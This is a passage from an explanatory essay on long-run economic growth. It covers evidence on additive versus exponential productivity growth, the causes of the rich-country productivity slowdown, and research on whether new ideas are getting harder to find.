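| United States, 1890–2019 | 20 | 0.145 | 0.209 |
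| 23 countries, 1890–2019 | 10 | 0.130 | 0.171 |
| 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 | 0.102 | 0.162 |

*Root mean square forecast error for TFP, as a share of its average level in the sample.*

The additive forecasts were better in all 23 countries and also in Taiwan, where TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017. Extrapolating Taiwan's percentage growth rates would have greatly overestimated its TFP.

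Jones and colleagues, including Philippon, estimate the probability that growth is exponential rather than additive. They start at 90 percent in 1890 and raise or lower the probability each year according to how well each model had forecast that year's TFP ten years earlier. It hardly changes up to 1960 but falls from the 1970s, and by 2022 they are almost certain that growth is additive. The mean squared error of the ten-year forecasts is 0.068 for the additive model and 0.158 for the exponential one.

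The additive model also does better than the exponential one in almost all of the 23 countries. The paper names Ireland as the exception, although in its table of forecast errors the additive model does worse only in Greece. China's record is ambiguous because its growth took off around 1980. The paper also finds that professional forecasters behave as if growth were additive. Ten-year productivity forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which go back to 1992, match the additive model much better than the exponential one.

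Other researchers have tested income per person directly, without estimating TFP. In *Is Post-War Economic Growth Exponential?* (2006), Sören Wibe and Ola Carlén apply the Box-Cox method to 25 rich countries in the OECD. It uses an equation that covers both kinds of growth:

y^λ = a + b × t

If λ is 1, income rises in a straight line, and as λ approaches zero the path becomes exponential. Estimating λ therefore shows which shape fits the data better. Wibe and Carlén conclude that economists should use linear models for post-war growth, and that exponential ones lead to bad forecasts.

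In *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016), Lange, Pütz and Kopp study 18 mature economies from 1960 to 2013, using time-series models that predict each year's change in income from earlier changes and shocks. In the version published in 2018, they find that eleven countries grew along a nearly straight line, five grew exponentially at low rates, and only two had the faster exponential growth that economists commonly discuss.

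*Real GDP per capita in developed countries* (Kitov, 2008) models trend GDP per capita as rising by a constant amount each year, so the growth rate falls as income rises. Between 1950 and 2004, yearly gains barely rose in the United States, Japan, France, Italy and Spain, but rose more clearly in Britain, Australia and Canada.

The claim that income grows along a straight line is stronger than the claim that TFP does, because yearly gains in income still grow when TFP is additive, meaning that it rises by a constant amount each year. If TFP is additive and capital's exponent α is a third, income to the power of two-thirds rises along a straight line, so λ is two-thirds. US TFP nearly tripled between 1947 and 2019, so under additive TFP the yearly gain in output per hour should have grown by about two-thirds. The gain would have stayed the same if output per hour had grown along a straight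 line, and would have grown more than fourfold if output per hour had grown at a constant percentage rate.

Years before most of these tests, Groth, Koch and Steger (2006) argued in *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth* that growth theory needed a broader concept of regular growth than exponential growth. Growth with λ between zero and one fits that concept.

### Why these tests do not settle the matter

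A straight line tends to fit samples that start soon after the war better than an exponential curve does, because rebuilding and catch-up made growth unusually fast at the beginning. Suppose an economy grows by 4 percent a year from 1960 to 1973 and by 1.5 percent a year after that. Its income rises from 100 to 167 in 1973, 224 in 1993 and 302 in 2013. A straight line between the end points passes through 150 in 1973 and 226 in 1993, while a single exponential curve passes through 131 and 199. The straight line fits much better, even though the economy grew exponentially in both periods and its growth rate changed only once.

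According to The Edge Markets' *Economics might be very wrong about growth*, Lange's team started its data in 1960 to avoid the effects of the war. That excludes postwar rebuilding but not catch-up growth, since Western Europe was still gaining on the United States until the 1980s. Catch-up growth weakens the result for Europe and Japan, but it matters less for the United States, which was already at the frontier and had no destroyed factories to replace.

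The American result depends more on how far back the data go. In Philippon's own figures, which set TFP to 1 in 1890, TFP rises by 0.017 a year until about 1933 and by 0.057 a year after that, reaching about 8 in 2019. A forecaster in 1933 who expected TFP to keep rising by 0.017 a year would have predicted about 3.2 for 2019. One who extended the average percentage growth rate since 1890 would have predicted a little over 5, still too low but much closer. The additive model therefore predicts TFP better than constant percentage growth does within the period since the 1930s, but worse across the break that began that period.

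In *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter cites a critique that reaches a similar conclusion. According to the critique, exponential curves do better than straight lines over longer periods in a fair comparison, and the straight line's recent success comes mostly from assumptions about the size of random errors, not from the trend.

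The point about errors is serious because yearly swings in US TFP shrank to less than a third of their pre-war size in percentage terms but hardly changed in absolute terms. A model with errors of constant absolute size therefore has an advantage whether or not its trend is right. Jones and colleagues partly answer this. The additive model still does better when they let the size of the errors change up to three times in both models, and when they compare only the central forecasts and ignore the errors' assumed size. It also does better when they let the exponential growth rate break twice and the additive gain only once.

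They reject the strong upward curve of exponential growth but say that they could not reject a weaker one. In a later version of their paper, they claim strong evidence only for the United States and describe TFP growth there as "conditionally additive", which allows the size of the yearly gain to change, as it did around 1930.

More data will not quickly show whether growth is exponential or additive. Philippon projects US GDP from 2020 to 2060, assuming a constant population. The economy becomes twice as large in the exponential model, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6, and 1.59 times as large in the additive model, with a range of 1.42 to 1.76. An economy 1.7 times as large in 2060 would be consistent with both.

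For very long periods, he suggests a hybrid in which the yearly gain stays the same until a new general purpose technology, one that changes many industries at once, starts a new era. The chance of this in any year is 0.5 to 1 percent, which means a new era about every one to two centuries. The new gain is proportional to the level of TFP at that moment, so growth can be much faster at the start of an era than at the end of the last one. The growth rate then falls until the next era begins. On this account, another new era could reverse the present fall in growth rates.

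### Two readings of the steady rate

Charles Jones sees two possible explanations for 150 years of steady growth at about 2 percent a year. Even the greatest inventions may not raise growth above that rate, in which case AI probably won't either. Or growth may have stayed at 2 percent only because new technologies kept arriving as the effects of older ones faded. AI could then be the latest of these technologies, keeping growth at 2 percent for a while longer, a view he calls pessimistic but possible.

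Additive estimates suggest that if the yearly gain in US TFP had stayed at its pre-1933 size, TFP growth would have fallen to about 0.5 percent a year by 2019. Instead the gain more than tripled, which Philippon attributes to electrification and the internal combustion engine. TFP growth jumped to over 3 percent a year and then declined gradually. So a set of great inventions seems to have raised growth well above its usual rate for a time, which weakens the case for a strict ceiling. But some of the jump was recovery from the Depression, which reached its low point in 1933.

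Neither reading makes 2 percent a maximum. A ceiling would hold growth down even when its causes became stronger, and a steady average can't show that, because growth would also be steady if its causes had grown at a steady pace. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) argues that long-run growth depends on growth in the number of people looking for ideas. He also argues that rising education and a rising share of investment in research have lifted American growth since the 1950s, and that neither can rise forever. If he is right, the United States can't sustain 2 percent on its own, and growth will fall below that rate without having hit a ceiling.

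Growth could also speed up. In the abstract of the 2026 essay, Jones describes US growth as stable for 150 years but thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate it. The hardest tasks to automate, which he calls weak links, would slow the acceleration but not rule it out.

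## Why did growth in rich countries slow after the 1970s?

American income per person stayed close to a trend of 2 percent annual growth for decades after the war, but growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, slowed sharply in the early 1970s, picked up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. The slowdown of the 1970s was much larger in Europe and Japan, and Europe had no pickup in the 1990s.

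### How large the slowdown was

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* provides the official American figures, which cover private business outside farming and use the term "multifactor productivity" for TFP. *The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity* (Bergeaud, 2024) provides figures for the whole American economy and the euro area, using the same method for both. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) reports labour productivity for Japan together with Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

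| | Post-war boom | To the mid-1990s | To the mid-2000s | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US private business, output per hour | 2.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| US private business, TFP | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| US whole economy, output per hour | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| US whole economy, TFP | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| US GDP per capita | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Euro area, output per hour | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
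| Euro area, TFP | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Euro area, GDP per capita | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Japan and four neighbours, output per hour | 6.7 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

*Growth in percent a year. US private business: 1948–73, 1973–97, 1997–2005, 2005–18. US whole economy and euro area: 1950–75, 1975–95, 1995–2005, 2005–22. Japan and neighbours: 1950–70, 1970–96, 1996–2006, 2006–16. Some figures are sums or averages of the published ones.*

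The last row probably overstates Japan's recent growth, because South Korea and Taiwan caught up later.

American output per hour grew only about half as fast after the early 1970s as before, yet GDP per capita barely slowed until 2005. Between 1975 and 1995, the share of Americans with jobs rose by 0.7 percent a year as women joined the workforce and the baby boomers grew up, which made up for most of the lost productivity growth. After 2005 the share began to fall. The steady growth in American GDP per capita was therefore partly luck, since employment happened to rise when productivity growth slowed.

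Yearly figures for US business show the later slowdown began before the financial crisis. Growth in output per hour peaked at 4.3 percent in 2002 and averaged 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2008, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It jumped above 3 percent in 2009 and 2010, after firms had shed workers, then averaged 0.8 percent from 2011 to 2018. It has since picked up, to 2.1 percent in 2025, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026).

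### Could the slowdown be a measurement error?

Some economists think that productivity growth hardly slowed after 2004 and that the statistics miss the benefits of digital goods. A free map on a phone adds almost nothing to GDP, however useful it is. Price indexes can also miss improvements in quality. If this year's phone costs the same as last year's but works twice as well, statisticians who overlook the improvement record no growth when output has really doubled. But GDP has always left out much of what people gain from the things they buy. For this omission to explain the slowdown, it must have grown a lot after 2004.

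Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, estimates that American GDP in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person, without the slowdown after 2004. Quarterly growth in output per hour across the whole economy fell by 0.324 percentage points, which compounds to about 15 percent over 43 quarters, and GDP in 2015 was $18.06 trillion. Estimates based on other productivity series range from $2.4 trillion to $3.5 trillion. CSLS (2017), a report from Canada's Centre for the Study of Living Standards, estimates a loss of $2.9 trillion in 2015 and $13.8 trillion in total since 2005.

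Estimates of what the internet is worth to its users fall far short of this. After Syverson updates them to 2015, most studies put the benefit of broadband, beyond what people pay for it, at between $17 billion and $132 billion. A much larger estimate counts the time people spend online:

- Syverson takes the 10.8 hours a day that people spend neither working nor on sleep and personal care, and values each at the average after-tax wage of $21.90.
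- Adding ordinary income gives $128,400 a year per person.
- He takes the benefit of internet access to be 3 percent of this, the highest figure in the study whose method he follows, for the 80 percent of people who have broadband at home.
- Subtracting the benefit that existed in 2004 leaves a gain of $842 billion.

That is 31 percent of the missing output, so it would restore about 0.4 points of a slowdown of 1.3 points a year.

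The digital industries would also need an implausible amount of unmeasured growth to account for all the missing output. Their measured real output, minus what they buy from other industries, rose by 64 percent between 2004 and 2015. Their true output on the same basis would have had to rise nearly fivefold.

Comparisons between countries are also evidence against mismeasurement as the cause. Labour productivity growth slowed in every country for which Syverson had data except Spain, 29 of 30 in all, and the average fell from 2.6 to 1.4 percent a year. If unmeasured digital goods were the cause, the slowdown should be larger where people use or produce more of them, but he found no such relationship.

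One version of the mismeasurement hypothesis holds that firms pay workers to make products and then give the products away. If so, national income would exceed measured output. It did, but the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and came from profits rather than wages.

Syverson doesn't consider any of these tests decisive by itself, but I would add that they all point the same way.

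Recent studies find that mismeasurement does not fully explain the slowdown. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2025), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, still find slower growth in total factor productivity in the United States and the large European economies after allowing for data revisions and for intangible assets such as software. Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2021), in *Why is Productivity slowing down?*, find that annual productivity growth in five advanced economies was 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points lower after 2005 than before. They treat mismeasurement as one of several causes, none of which is enough alone to explain the slowdown.

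### The end of catch-up in Europe and Japan

Europe's post-war boom was mostly catch-up with the United States. Between 1913 and 1950, TFP grew by 2.5 percent a year in the United States and 0.9 percent in the euro area countries, so the ratio of American to euro area TFP rose by about 80 percent. War and depression had delayed Europe's adoption of electricity, motor vehicles and mass production. On Bergeaud's rounded figures, Europe's faster TFP growth from 1950 to 1995 reversed over nine-tenths of its relative decline since 1913. Banque de France (2015) describes the same catch-up in Britain and Japan, where reconstruction and American technology renewed the industrial base.

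By 1995 the euro area had caught up with the United States in output per hour worked ($47.1 compared with $46.6, at 2015 prices). The slowdown from the end of catch-up growth was therefore a one-time adjustment.

In the euro area, total factor productivity (TFP) growth was 3.1 percentage points lower in 2005–22 than in 1950–75. In the United States, it was 1.1 points lower. If the US decline is a rough measure of the slowdown at the frontier, that slowdown explains about a third of the euro area's decline. The rest comes from the end of catch-up and from Europe falling behind again after 1995.

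Europe has also fallen behind the United States since the mid-1990s, which is a separate problem from the end of catch-up growth. Between 1995 and 2024, output per hour rose by almost 61 percent in the United States and by 39 percent in the European Union, according to the Bundesbank's *European productivity and standard of living*. Europe largely missed the productivity boom that computers brought to America. Research cited by the Banque de France attributes this to less educated workforces and stricter regulation of labour and product markets. Bergeaud blames fragmented research policy and weak links between universities and companies, which left European research concentrated in industries such as cars and appliances.

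This part of the slowdown is reversible in principle, because the better technology already exists. The gap in output per hour passed 20 percent in 2023. Closing it over twenty years would raise annual European growth by about one percentage point during that period.

### Oil prices

The price of oil soared in 1973, just as the post-war boom ended. Expensive energy makes some machines unprofitable to run and leads engineers to focus on saving fuel instead of labour. In US business, total factor productivity (TFP) did not grow between 1973 and 1981. Barry Eichengreen, Donghyun Park and Kwanho Shin identified as many as 77 sharp and lasting slowdowns in TFP across many countries. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015) quotes their finding that energy-price shocks were among the global factors behind these slowdowns.

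Oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s, but American TFP growth recovered only to 0.7 percent a year between 1981 and 1997, compared with 2.0 percent between 1960 and 1973. Some statistical tests also date the slowdown to the late 1960s, before the oil shock. Oil prices therefore help explain why growth was so weak in the 1970s, but not why it stayed low for two decades.

Higher energy prices also seem to have too small an effect to explain the slowdown. Suppose energy makes up 5 percent of firms' costs and firms respond to higher prices by using a fifth less of it. The result is a one-time fall in output of about 1 percent, which, spread over twenty years, takes about 0.05 percentage points off annual growth.

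### Gordon's great inventions

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks the fast growth of the mid-twentieth century was the exception. American output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year between 1920 and 1970. He attributes this to a cluster of inventions from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, including electricity, the internal combustion engine, the telephone, modern chemicals and running water.

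Many effects of earlier inventions could happen only once. Americans moved from the countryside to cities. Travel sped up from the horse and the sailing ship in 1820 to the Boeing 707 in 1958. Heating and air conditioning made indoor temperatures comfortable all year, which leaves little to improve.

In Gordon's account, computers gave growth a smaller boost that lasted only from 1996 to 2006. They replaced retyping, paper catalogues and hand calculation, and offices had largely finished that change by the end of that period. Computers did much less for construction, mining, transport, health care and education.

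The long-run productivity data fit this explanation fairly well. In Bergeaud's figures, American TFP grew by 1.0 percent a year before the First World War, 2.5 percent from 1913 to 1950 and 1.7 percent in the next quarter century, and then its growth slowed to 1.0 percent. Fernald (2014) also found that the slowdown of the 2000s was concentrated in industries that produce information technology or use it intensively. He concluded that growth had returned to roughly its pace from 1973 to 1995 after an unusual boom.

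In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012) also expects six "headwinds" to slow growth even if innovation continues at its recent pace. They are demography, education, inequality, globalization, energy and the environment, and debt. Together they would cut American growth to half or less of the 1.9 percent a year it averaged between 1860 and 2007.

Income per person grew by 0.9 percent a year between 2005 and 2022, which matches this forecast so far, though the period includes a financial crisis and a pandemic. The headwinds work in different ways, and inequality mainly affects who receives the growth. In Gordon's preferred figures, the pre-tax income of the bottom 90 percent of adults grew half a percentage point a year more slowly than the average between 1970 and 2014.

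Gordon's arguments about future inventions are weaker. In one thought experiment, described in the Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers*, people must choose between keeping everything invented before 2002, including running water, and keeping only what came later. Almost everyone gives up the later inventions. But the choice compares the inventions of all earlier history with those of about ten years, so it shows little about whether each decade's inventions are becoming less important.

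Gordon also disputes the historian Joel Mokyr's prediction that technology could change life as much in the foreseeable future as it has since the American Civil War. If that means 150 years' worth of change in 50 years, Gordon calculates that productivity would have to grow by 6 percent a year. His arithmetic is right, since 2 percent growth for 150 years and 6 percent growth for 50 years both multiply output per hour by almost 20. But 2 percent growth multiplies it by only 2.7 in 50 years, so growth could continue at its old rate even if Mokyr is far too optimistic.

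Syverson's reply draws on the history of electricity. In an article from the American Economic Association, he describes two decades of slow productivity growth after electric machines arrived, then a decade of fast growth, another slowdown and a second period of fast growth. Factories first replaced old machines with electric ones, and only later reorganised work around them. If information technology follows this pattern, it could still bring a second wave of fast growth.

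Gordon's account implies a lasting limit only if no future innovation is as important as electricity. In the abstract of his 2012 paper, he argues that because growth was almost absent before 1750, there is "no guarantee that growth will continue indefinitely". That is true, but the lack of a guarantee isn't evidence that growth will stop. A stronger case for a limit would have to show that new ideas are becoming systematically harder to find.

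### Vollrath's accounting

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, reads the American slowdown as mostly a result of success. US GDP per capita grew by 2.25 percent a year between 1950 and 2000 and by 1.00 percent between 2000 and 2016. Vollrath (2021), in *Fully Grown*, divides the difference as follows:

| Cause | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Smaller families and ageing | 0.80 |
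| Shift from goods to services | 0.20 |
| Less movement of workers and capital between firms | 0.15 |
| Less movement between places | 0.10 |
| Taxes, regulation, trade and inequality | 0 |

The largest part of the slowdown, 0.80 percentage points of yearly growth, came from the change in the number of workers per inhabitant. A rising share of workers added 0.45 points in the second half of the twentieth century, and a falling share subtracted 0.35 points after 2000. Families became smaller because incomes rose, the pill became available and women had more opportunities to work. Rapid productivity growth in manufacturing made goods so cheap that spending shifted to services, where productivity rises more slowly.

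Vollrath's tally doesn't match his own growth accounting line by line. Rising education contributed 0.70 percentage points a year to growth before 2000 and 0.31 after, but the tally has no line for education. His measure of productivity growth fell by 0.25 points, less than the 0.45 he assigns to services and reduced movement. The smaller items in the tally are therefore less certain than they look.

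Critics also doubt that the fall in employment was entirely a sign of success. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, points out that the share of Americans aged 15 to 64 in the workforce fell by more than four points between 2000 and 2020, and that the workforce would otherwise be 5 percent bigger. Retirement can't explain a fall in that age group. Spread over twenty years, the 5 percent shortfall comes to about 0.25 points a year, almost a third of the largest item in Vollrath's breakdown of the slowdown. Gordon gives evidence for both sides. He cites an estimate that ageing caused 2.5 of the 3.2 points by which participation among all adults fell between 2007 and 2017, but he also reports that the rate for men aged 25 to 54 has fallen from 98 percent in the 1950s to 88 percent.

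The measured size of the productivity slowdown also depends on the dates compared. Vollrath's later period starts in 2000 and includes several boom years for productivity, which makes the slowdown look small. Gordon compares 1970–2006 with 2006–2016 and finds that growth in output per person aged 16 and over fell by 1.40 percentage points, with 0.78 due to slower productivity growth and 0.62 to fewer hours per person. Vollrath's earlier period also averages the years before and after the 1970s, so his account can't explain why productivity growth slowed then.

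It doesn't apply to Europe either. The share of people with jobs in the euro area rose by 0.4 percent a year between 2005 and 2022, so Europe's slow growth came from productivity and shorter working hours.

Once the baby boomers have retired and the age structure settles, workers per inhabitant will stop falling and ageing will no longer slow growth. But growth would not return to 2.25 percent, because much of that rate came from rising employment and education. Productivity alone contributed 1.26 percentage points a year after 2000.

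### Investment, the financial crisis and competition

Weak investment, measured by capital per hour, accounts for 34 percent of the American slowdown after 2005, according to an official study quoted in Conversable Economist's *The US Productivity Slowdown after 2005* (2021). But weak investment may itself be a result of slower technical progress. In Solow's model, with a capital exponent of one third, each percentage point of lost growth in total factor productivity (TFP) eventually lowers growth by another half point through slower capital accumulation. TFP growth in US business fell by 1.3 points, so the model predicts a loss of 0.65 points from capital, close to the actual loss of 0.6.

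The financial crisis of 2008 is a plausible cause of slower growth because it cut lending and investment in many countries at once. If it caused the slowdown, growth should eventually recover, even if the lost income never returns. Fernald and his co-authors find it hard to distinguish the effects of the crisis from a common decline in trend growth. They lean toward the decline in trend because American productivity slowed before the recession began. Inklaar (2020), in *Does Disappointing European Productivity Growth Reflect a Slowing Trend?*, emphasises that European productivity also grew slowly before the crisis.

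Weaker competition could slow growth even if inventors remained as productive as before. Part of productivity growth comes from workers moving to more productive firms. Suppose the average worker produces $60 an hour, and each year 1 percent of workers move from firms where they produce $40 an hour to firms where they produce $80. Average output per hour rises by 40 cents a year, or 0.67 percent. If only half as many workers move, growth falls by a third of a percentage point. Economists call this turnover of jobs and firms business dynamism, and several studies that Syverson cites document its decline in the United States.

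A decline in dynamism is the most clearly reversible of these causes, since governments can make it easier to start firms, change jobs or move to expensive cities. But productivity slowed in nearly all rich countries at about the same time, so a purely American failure is unlikely to be the main cause. Vollrath also estimates that restoring both kinds of movement to their earlier levels would raise American growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

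## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

In Solow's model, lasting growth comes from technical progress. Since the 1990s, most growth theories have explained that progress by the discovery of ideas, such as designs, formulas, methods and software. If each discovery takes more work than the last, growth will slow unless research effort keeps increasing.

### Why ideas can raise everyone's income

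Paul Romer built his 1990 theory of growth on a property of ideas called nonrivalry: any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Charles Jones (2022) illustrates this in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* with computers and software. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but programmers have to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of them to use it. An idea is still nonrival when a patent or trade secret keeps some people from using it.

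Because ideas are nonrival, a company can double its output by building a second identical factory, with the same machines and number of workers, without inventing its product again. Doubling the machines and workers doubles output, so doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it, which economists call increasing returns to scale. Income per person depends on capital *per person*, since a larger workforce has to share its machines, but it depends on the *total* stock of ideas. A larger population can find more ideas, and every person benefits from all of them.

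### The idea production function

Jones uses this equation for the rate of technical progress:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is one half, it raises the rate by only 41 percent. The exponent β (unrelated to the land exponent in the Malthusian equation) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, the same number of researchers produces a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances.

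In Romer's model, β is zero, so a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever, and doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. Kremer's theory of prehistoric growth made the same assumption about the whole population. Economists call such models fully endogenous, because a policy that moves more people into research permanently raises growth. They call models with β above zero semi-endogenous.

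To find the long-run growth rate, suppose that output equals A^σ times the number of workers who make goods, so σ measures how strongly technology raises output. Suppose also that a fixed share of the population works in research and that the population grows at a constant rate *n*.

1. Output per person is proportional to A^σ, so income per person grows σ times as fast as technology.
2. Technology grows at a constant rate only if R^λ × A^(−β) stays constant. The first factor grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and the second shrinks at β times the growth rate of technology. These two rates must be equal.
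3. Technology therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of researchers.
4. Researchers are a fixed share of the population, so their number grows at the rate *n*, and:

growth of income per person = (λ × σ / β) × n

If λ and σ are both 1, β is 3 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person grows by about 0.33 percent a year. At that population growth rate, the number of researchers doubles every 70 years, and technology improves by 26 percent in the same time. Because β is 3, that improvement makes new ideas twice as hard to find (1.26 cubed is 2), so the doubling of researchers exactly offsets the added difficulty.

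The equation applies to the world, or at least to the group of countries that do research, not to each country separately. Luxembourg and Singapore use ideas from everywhere, so their own population growth is a poor predictor of their income growth.

Sceptics could object that semi-endogenous growth only replaces one convenient assumption with another. Romer's model requires β to be exactly zero, just as AK models require exactly constant returns to capital. Semi-endogenous models require population growth to be exactly proportional to population. Jones replies that people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their numbers, but no similar process makes ideas do so. This is a good reason to expect population to grow exponentially as long as birth rates don't fall too far, but it doesn't guarantee that they won't.

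### How Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity

The best-known evidence on β comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, calls it one of the most influential papers on the economics of innovation in the last decade. Charles Jones is one of its four authors, so it isn't an independent test of his theory, but others can check the data. The method starts from an identity:

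growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides research spending by the wage of skilled workers to get the effective number of researchers. If firms spend $10 million when a skilled worker earns $50,000, they can pay 200 researchers. If spending and wages both double, they can still pay 200. Dividing by the general price level instead would count salary increases above inflation as additional research.

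In the US economy as a whole, TFP growth has been stable or falling since the 1930s, while research effort has risen more than twentyfold. Research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year, halving roughly every 14 years. Dividing that rate by technology growth of 1.5 percent a year gives a β of about 3.4, which Jones rounds to 3.

### Computer chips

From the early 1970s to about 2010, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew by 35 percent a year, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They added up the research spending of firms such as Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments, and included older companies like Fairchild Semiconductor to avoid understating the early effort.

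Research productivity fell on every definition, but the size of the decline depends on which spending counts as chip research. In Bui's summary, it falls by a factor of 8 on a narrow definition and 26 on a broad one. With the industry's TFP growth as the measure of progress instead of transistor counts, the factor ranges from 5 to 13.

Moore's Law is the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but chips have the lowest β of any case in the paper, about 0.2. Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year while chip density grew by 35 percent a year, so each doubling of density made research only slightly harder. To keep density growing at the same rate, the industry needs about 15 percent more researchers after each doubling. The whole economy, with a β of 3, needs eight times as many researchers after its technology doubles.

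### Crops, medicine and firms

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in crops by the growth of yields per acre rather than output per farmer, because output per farmer also depends on machinery. For diseases, they estimated how many years of life lower death rates save. If cancer causes a fifth of deaths among people with 20 years left to live, a 5 percent fall in cancer mortality adds about 0.2 years to their lives. Because life expectancy rises by a steady number of years each decade, they compared research effort with years gained rather than with percentage growth. They had no spending data by disease, so they measured research effort by counting medical publications.

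| | Narrow measure: effort | Narrow measure: productivity | Broad measure: effort | Broad measure: productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | × 23.0 | ÷ 52.2 | × 5.3 | ÷ 12.0 |
| Soybeans | × 23.4 | ÷ 18.7 | × 7.3 | ÷ 5.8 |
| Cotton | × 10.6 | ÷ 3.8 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| Wheat | × 6.1 | ÷ 11.7 | × 2.0 | ÷ 3.8 |
| All cancers | × 14.1 | ÷ 4.8 | × 3.5 | ÷ 1.2 |
| Breast cancer | × 16.3 | ÷ 22.6 | × 5.9 | ÷ 8.2 |
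| Heart disease | × 24.2 | ÷ 25.3 | × 5.1 | ÷ 5.3 |

*Change in research effort and research productivity: 1969–2009 for crops, and roughly 30 to 45 years for diseases. The narrow measure covers seed research or clinical trials. The broad measure adds crop protection, such as pesticides, or counts all publications.*

Research productivity fell in 13 of the 14 comparisons, but by widely varying amounts. The exception is cotton on the broad measure. Cancer research hardly became less productive if all publications count as effort. Its productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then declined. Corn's large fall reflects slower progress as well as more research, since the figures imply that yields were growing less than half as fast at the end as at the start. Jones puts β at around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

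The firm-level evidence covers more of the economy but measures ideas less directly. Among 469 listed American firms with three decades of data, effective research rose 3.8-fold and its productivity, measured by sales growth, fell 9.2-fold. Sales growth is a poor measure of new ideas because successful young companies slow down as they saturate their markets, even if their research is good. Data from the US census of manufacturing show a smaller total decline in research productivity, by a factor of 2.2. Counting scientists instead of research spending hardly changes the result, so the wage adjustment can't explain it.

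More recent data point in the same direction. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, find that growth in output per hour in American manufacturing fell from about 3.5 percent a year in 1987–2007 to near zero in 2010–2022, and that the slowdown was broad-based across firms and industries. Because research spending rose at the same time, they attribute the slowdown to declining research productivity rather than less research effort. But research productivity, like TFP, is calculated as a remainder, so anything else that slows growth, such as weak demand after the financial crisis, also lowers it. Twelve years is also a short period for judging a long-run trend.

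### Counting researchers

Official statistics miss much of the work that produces ideas. Jones notes that most measured research takes place in manufacturing, which employs less than 10 percent of American workers, and that the effort of starting a new firm usually doesn't count as research. Statisticians must also decide how many German, Japanese and Chinese researchers to include when they explain American growth.

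A constant amount of uncounted work could matter a great deal if much early invention took place outside laboratories. Suppose measured effort rises from 1 to 20 over 70 years, and that mechanics, farmers and shopkeepers contribute another 10 throughout. Total effort then rises only from 11 to 30, or 1.4 percent a year instead of 4.3. If technology grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year, ideas still get harder to find, but β is about 1 rather than 3, and population growth of 1 percent supports long-run growth of about 1 percent instead of 0.35.

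Changes to the official figures alone make less difference. In the paper's online appendix (2019), a different wage adjustment gives a β of 2.5, and broader counts of researchers give a similar or larger fall in research productivity. Uncertainty about λ also hardly affects the forecast. Data on steady growth determine only the ratio of λ to β, so if λ is one half instead of 1, the estimate of β also halves and the forecast for long-run growth stays the same.

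Measurement error is unlikely to explain the fall in research productivity. Measured research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years, so constant research productivity would require true growth to double just as often. If growth had started at 2 percent in 1940 and doubled every 13 years, it would have reached 32 percent a year by 1992. Understating growth by one percentage point in every year would explain little of this gap.

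### Spreading research over more products

Another group of models is consistent with the growth in total research effort but keeps β at zero for each product. The number of products grows with the population, and researchers spread out among them. Suppose 100 researchers work on ten products and each product improves by 2 percent a year. If both numbers double, every product still has ten researchers and improves by 2 percent. Total research productivity appears to have halved, although no product has become harder to improve. In these models, growth depends on the share of people who do research, and it can continue with a constant population.

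Bloom and colleagues studied individual technologies partly to test this idea. Research effort on corn, a single product, rose many times over, but yields did not grow any faster. Chips show the same pattern. These cases are strong evidence against a β of zero for each product. The models also predict that growth will speed up when the share of people in research rises, if the number of products grows only as fast as the population. That share has risen for decades, but growth has not sped up.

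The case studies may still exaggerate the problem, because chips, corn and cancer were already established fields when the data begin. Bui suggests that research productivity might be rising in new fields such as artificial intelligence and gene editing, as it did for a while in cancer research. If research moves to new fields before the old ones become too difficult, progress could slow less in the whole economy than in any single technology. But the total figures already include new fields, and they also show a large decline in research productivity.

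### Harder by what standard?

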